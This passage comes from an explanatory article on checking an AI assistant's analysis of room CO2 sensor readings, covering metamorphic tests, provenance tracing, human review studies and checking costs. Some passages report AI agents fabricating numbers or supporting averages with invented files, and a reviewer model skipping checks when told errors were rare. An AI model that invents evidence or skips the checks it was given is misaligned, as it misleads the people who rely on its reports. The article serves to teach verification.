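    until = s.index[1:].append(pd.DatetimeIndex([end]))
    return np.average(s, weights=(until - s.index).total_seconds())

weighted_mean(co2.dropna(), end)    # 725   (end is 17:00)
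co2.resample("h").mean().mean()     # 800
```

The results differ because the function carries the 09:00 reading across the gap, while the last line skips the lost hours. Seeing the difference, the manager goes back to check the gap. If the zeros had stayed in the data, both calculations would have given 600, and their agreement would have been no evidence that 600 was right. The same is true when two models agree because they share a wrong assumption.

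Asking the assistant to check its own answer is less reliable than checking the answer against the raw readings. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. When an agent's own check reported an error, the report was right about 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong results, so a self-check that finds no error is weak evidence that the answer is correct. The agents repaired only about half of the errors they did detect.

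### Tests with a known outcome

The manager doesn't know the correct average in advance but does know how certain changes to the readings must affect it. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. The manager makes each change in a copy of the data and runs the assistant's program again. These are the results for the complete record:

| Change | What the mean must do | Plain mean | Time-weighted mean |
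|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,100 | 725 |
| Duplicate the 14:00 reading | Stay the same | 1,116 | 725 |
| Add a reading of 500 at 09:30 | Stay the same | 1,068 | 725 |
| Add 100 to every reading | Rise by 100 | 1,200 | 825 |

The plain mean fails two of the three tests. A duplicate can't change the time-weighted mean because no time passes between two readings with the same timestamp. Shuffling the rows must not change the mean either, but the `weighted_mean` function above works only if the rows are in time order. Adding `s = s.sort_index()` as its first line fixes that.

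You can test a program that looks for the highest reading by planting a peak of 3,000 ppm at 10:30. A correct program will return 3,000 ppm and 10:30. If it uses only the readings taken on the hour, it will return 1,400 ppm. If it confuses UTC with Berlin time, it will return 09:30. Peaks planted at 09:05 and 16:55 test whether the program covers the whole period. It must ignore a peak planted at 17:30, which is outside the period.

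Such tests are reliable only if their rules are correct. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of three language models, based on rules such as "rewording a question should not change the answer". When researchers inspected 937 of the apparent failures, only about 62% were real. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies the source of the rules, which testers often guess, as the method's lasting weakness. The rules in the table follow from the definition of a time-weighted mean, so any program that violates one has computed something other than that mean.

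The same study plants errors in correct models to measure what its tests can detect. Here, the planted error is leaving in the two zeros, which gives a time-weighted mean of 600. The mean stays at 600 when the manager duplicates a reading and rises to 700 when every reading goes up by 100. The program passes both tests even though its result is wrong, because the tests check the calculation and not the readings.

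Researchers also use this approach for database queries. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that looks for errors in generated SQL without a correct query to compare it with.

### Tracing each figure to its source

Suppose the assistant now writes: "CO2 averaged 800 ppm over the six hours with valid readings. It was above 1,000 ppm for two hours, a third of that time, which is typical for a Wednesday." The manager can list where each part came from:

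| Part of the answer | Source |
|---|---|
| 800 ppm | Output of the hourly calculation |
| Six hours | Count of hours with valid readings |
| 1,000 ppm | The manager's limit |
| Two hours | Output of the program |
| A third | 2 ÷ 6 |
| Typical for a Wednesday | None, because the program read only one day |

Searching the data for a number is a poor way to find out where it came from. A week of one-minute readings has 10,080 values. If they are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 400 to 1,500, almost any figure the assistant invents in that range will match a reading. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an audit of papers written by AI research agents, therefore uses this kind of search only as a baseline. It accepts only result files written by programs as evidence, because a number in the agent's own prose or code doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

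A stricter method gives each number an identity. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a proposal from the World Bank, describes it in four steps:

1. The data source returns each value with an identifier, its unit, and the place and period it belongs to.
2. The language model puts the identifier in a tag around the number when it writes the answer.
3. Ordinary software compares the tagged number with the stored value before the answer appears on the screen.
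4. The screen shows a mark next to a number that matches and a warning next to one that doesn't. A number without a tag gets no mark.

The display software ignores text such as "verified", so the model can't produce a mark by writing it. The operator decides how close a match has to be. In Solatorio's example, the source gives Philippine economic growth as 5.69201612823412% and the model writes 5.69%. This fails a rule that requires an exact match but passes one that allows rounding to two decimals. Another rule permits a small deviation if the text includes a word such as "about". With a tolerance of 1%, "about 730 ppm" would pass for a stored value of 725, but "730 ppm" would not.

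The proposal covers only values that already exist in the source and leaves averages and ratios to future work, so it could verify a single CO2 reading but not the calculated value of 800. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes a system for financial trading agents, checks derived numbers. It requires the formula to give the stated result and each input to have accepted evidence. Files that the model wrote or edited don't count as evidence from the calculation engine. In a sensor assistant, that rule would prevent the model from supporting an average with made-up readings it had written to a new file.

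A correct value can still have the wrong description, as when the answer reports the duct sensor's average as the room's. *NumTrace* (2026) addresses this problem in reports by financial-analyst agents. Its record for each number includes the exact source, the stated subject, period and unit, any formula used, and the first step at which the result went wrong. Finding that step requires a reference answer, which a building manager doesn't have, but the other fields would be just as useful for sensor readings.

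Any of these schemes might fail to flag the 600 ppm average, because its formula is right and the zeros are in the database. A good trace can also contain private information, such as when people were in a room. Dutta and Moharir recommend access controls and limits on how long operators keep traces.

If a check fails, the message should help the manager act on it. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes a system for clinical trial reports whose messages give the value found, the value expected and the place in the source. For the meeting room, the message could be "10:00 and 11:00: found 0 ppm, expected 350 to 5,000".

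### How well people check

People notice some errors in AI-made analyses but miss serious ones, even when they are looking for them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals explanations of eight analyses, warned them that the AI often makes mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who did best at finding flaws. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed the error. In a second survey, eight of nine noticed it when the explanation came in separate steps, but only four of nine did when each step also listed alternatives.

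The participants were better at spotting a wrong statement than at noticing an omission. That is a problem for sensor data, because an answer can leave out the lost hours without stating anything false.

Experience helps, but it doesn't guarantee a good check. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed 22 people with data analysis experience. In 41 of their 52 checks, they began with the AI's procedure, and they often turned to the data only after noticing a problem. One analyst worked out the expected result from the AI's explanation and code, found that it matched the AI's answer, and accepted that answer even though it was wrong. The manager can avoid this mistake by looking at the readings and estimating the average before reading how the assistant calculated it.

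In Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues' *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), ten biologists used Anthropic's Claude Science on their own tissue images, and all of them went back to the images to check its work. All ten also said that a full explanation and the code would not be enough to make them trust a result they couldn't see. One suspected an error, compared the output with the original image, and found that the agent had been right.

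Someone who checks the source data can still misinterpret it. Another participant saw unusually large cells and attributed them to the tissue, but the agent's choice of method had caused them. Similarly, a manager could see a reading of 1,400 ppm from a stuck sensor and conclude that a meeting room was full. Hugie and colleagues recorded 104 brief glances and 75 close inspections but did not assess whether the final analyses were correct.

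A better display can make checking faster without making it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people and an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, 16 of 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result even though a person was supervising. They then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable.

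The most encouraging result comes from Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. They asked 90 people to rate ten statements about visits to an online shop, four of them wrong, from -3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, one also saw the code, and one saw the steps and results behind each figure:

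| What people saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement and code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement, steps and results | 2.79 | -2.17 |

Without an explanation, people had no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the third group, the display also highlighted the errors in red, so the result shows that people respond well once a system has found an error, but not how many errors they would have found themselves.

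*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied people with little charting experience as they made charts with ChatGPT, and recorded only three attempts to verify the data. Several participants trusted charts because they looked clear. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) studied people who can read SQL, but did not measure whether they notice when a query runs but returns the wrong result.

### What checking costs

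*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. If someone reviews every result that carefully, the work can get at most about 3.7 times faster, however quick or accurate the AI is. Checking one CO2 average takes much less time, but the time spent checking still limits how much faster the work can get.

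Lijo also gives a simple model of when a check is worth the time. Suppose finding an existing error takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, fixing it takes $R$ minutes, and missing it costs $c$ minutes later. If a share $q$ of the answers is wrong, checking pays only when $q$ is above

$$q^{\dagger}=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}$$

and the best checking time is then $\kappa\ln(q/q^{\dagger})$. The table applies this to three decisions, assuming that 5% of answers are wrong, an error takes 5 minutes to find and fixing it takes 10. The costs of a missed error are also assumptions, and the 10-hour case uses Lijo's own example values for all but the 5%.

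| Decision | Cost of a missed error | Checking pays if the error rate is above | Best checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard note | 30 minutes | 25% | None |
| Ventilation change | 10 hours | 0.85% | 9 minutes |
| Public-health notice | 1,000 hours | 0.008% | 32 minutes |

A missed error in the notice does 100 times as much harm as one in the ventilation change, yet the best checking time is less than four times as long. In the model, each further minute of the same search is less likely to find anything new, and the search can eventually find every error. The second assumption is false for a drifting sensor, so more serious decisions need different kinds of checks as well as more time. The model also measures harm in minutes of work, which is a poor measure of illness.

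The calculation depends on knowing how often the assistant is wrong. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. It caught every error when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it mostly skipped the checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing an error corrected it, so the errors that got through were ones the reviewers hadn't checked.

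By the 95% formula used for the perfect score at Olsson Hall, the assistant would need 352 consecutive correct answers to similar questions to justify skipping the check for the ventilation change. For the public-health notice, it would need about 36,000, so a good record alone can hardly justify skipping the check.

The timing of a check also affects how much work it takes. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that when an agent made a mistake, people usually read the agent's whole history from the start, then had to correct the mistake and redo the later steps. With sensor data, a good time for a first check is just after the program has loaded the readings, when it is still easy to fix problems such as data from the wrong room or a missing morning of data.

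### Matching the checks to the decision

For a dashboard note such as "CO2 was higher than usual on Wednesday", software can run the checks on range, number of readings, time zone and units every time, with very little computation. It should show the number of missing hours next to the figure. A person can check a few notes each month to estimate how often they are wrong.

A ventilation change affects energy bills and the people in the room, so the manager should also look at the raw rows and recompute the figure that the decision depends on. One Wednesday isn't enough evidence for changing a permanent schedule, so the calculation should cover several typical weeks. Placing a second, recently calibrated sensor in the room for a day can reveal drift in the original one. The manager can then try the new schedule for a week and compare the readings, since a change in airflow is easy to reverse.

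Before a public-health notice goes out, a second person needs to recompute its main figures from the original station readings without using the assistant's code. That person should also compare nearby stations, confirm that the limit applies to the same averaging period as the figure, and trace every number in the text to its source. If the readings suggest immediate danger, the agency may have to warn people before these checks are finished. It can then call the figure provisional, say which checks remain, and correct the notice if they change the result.
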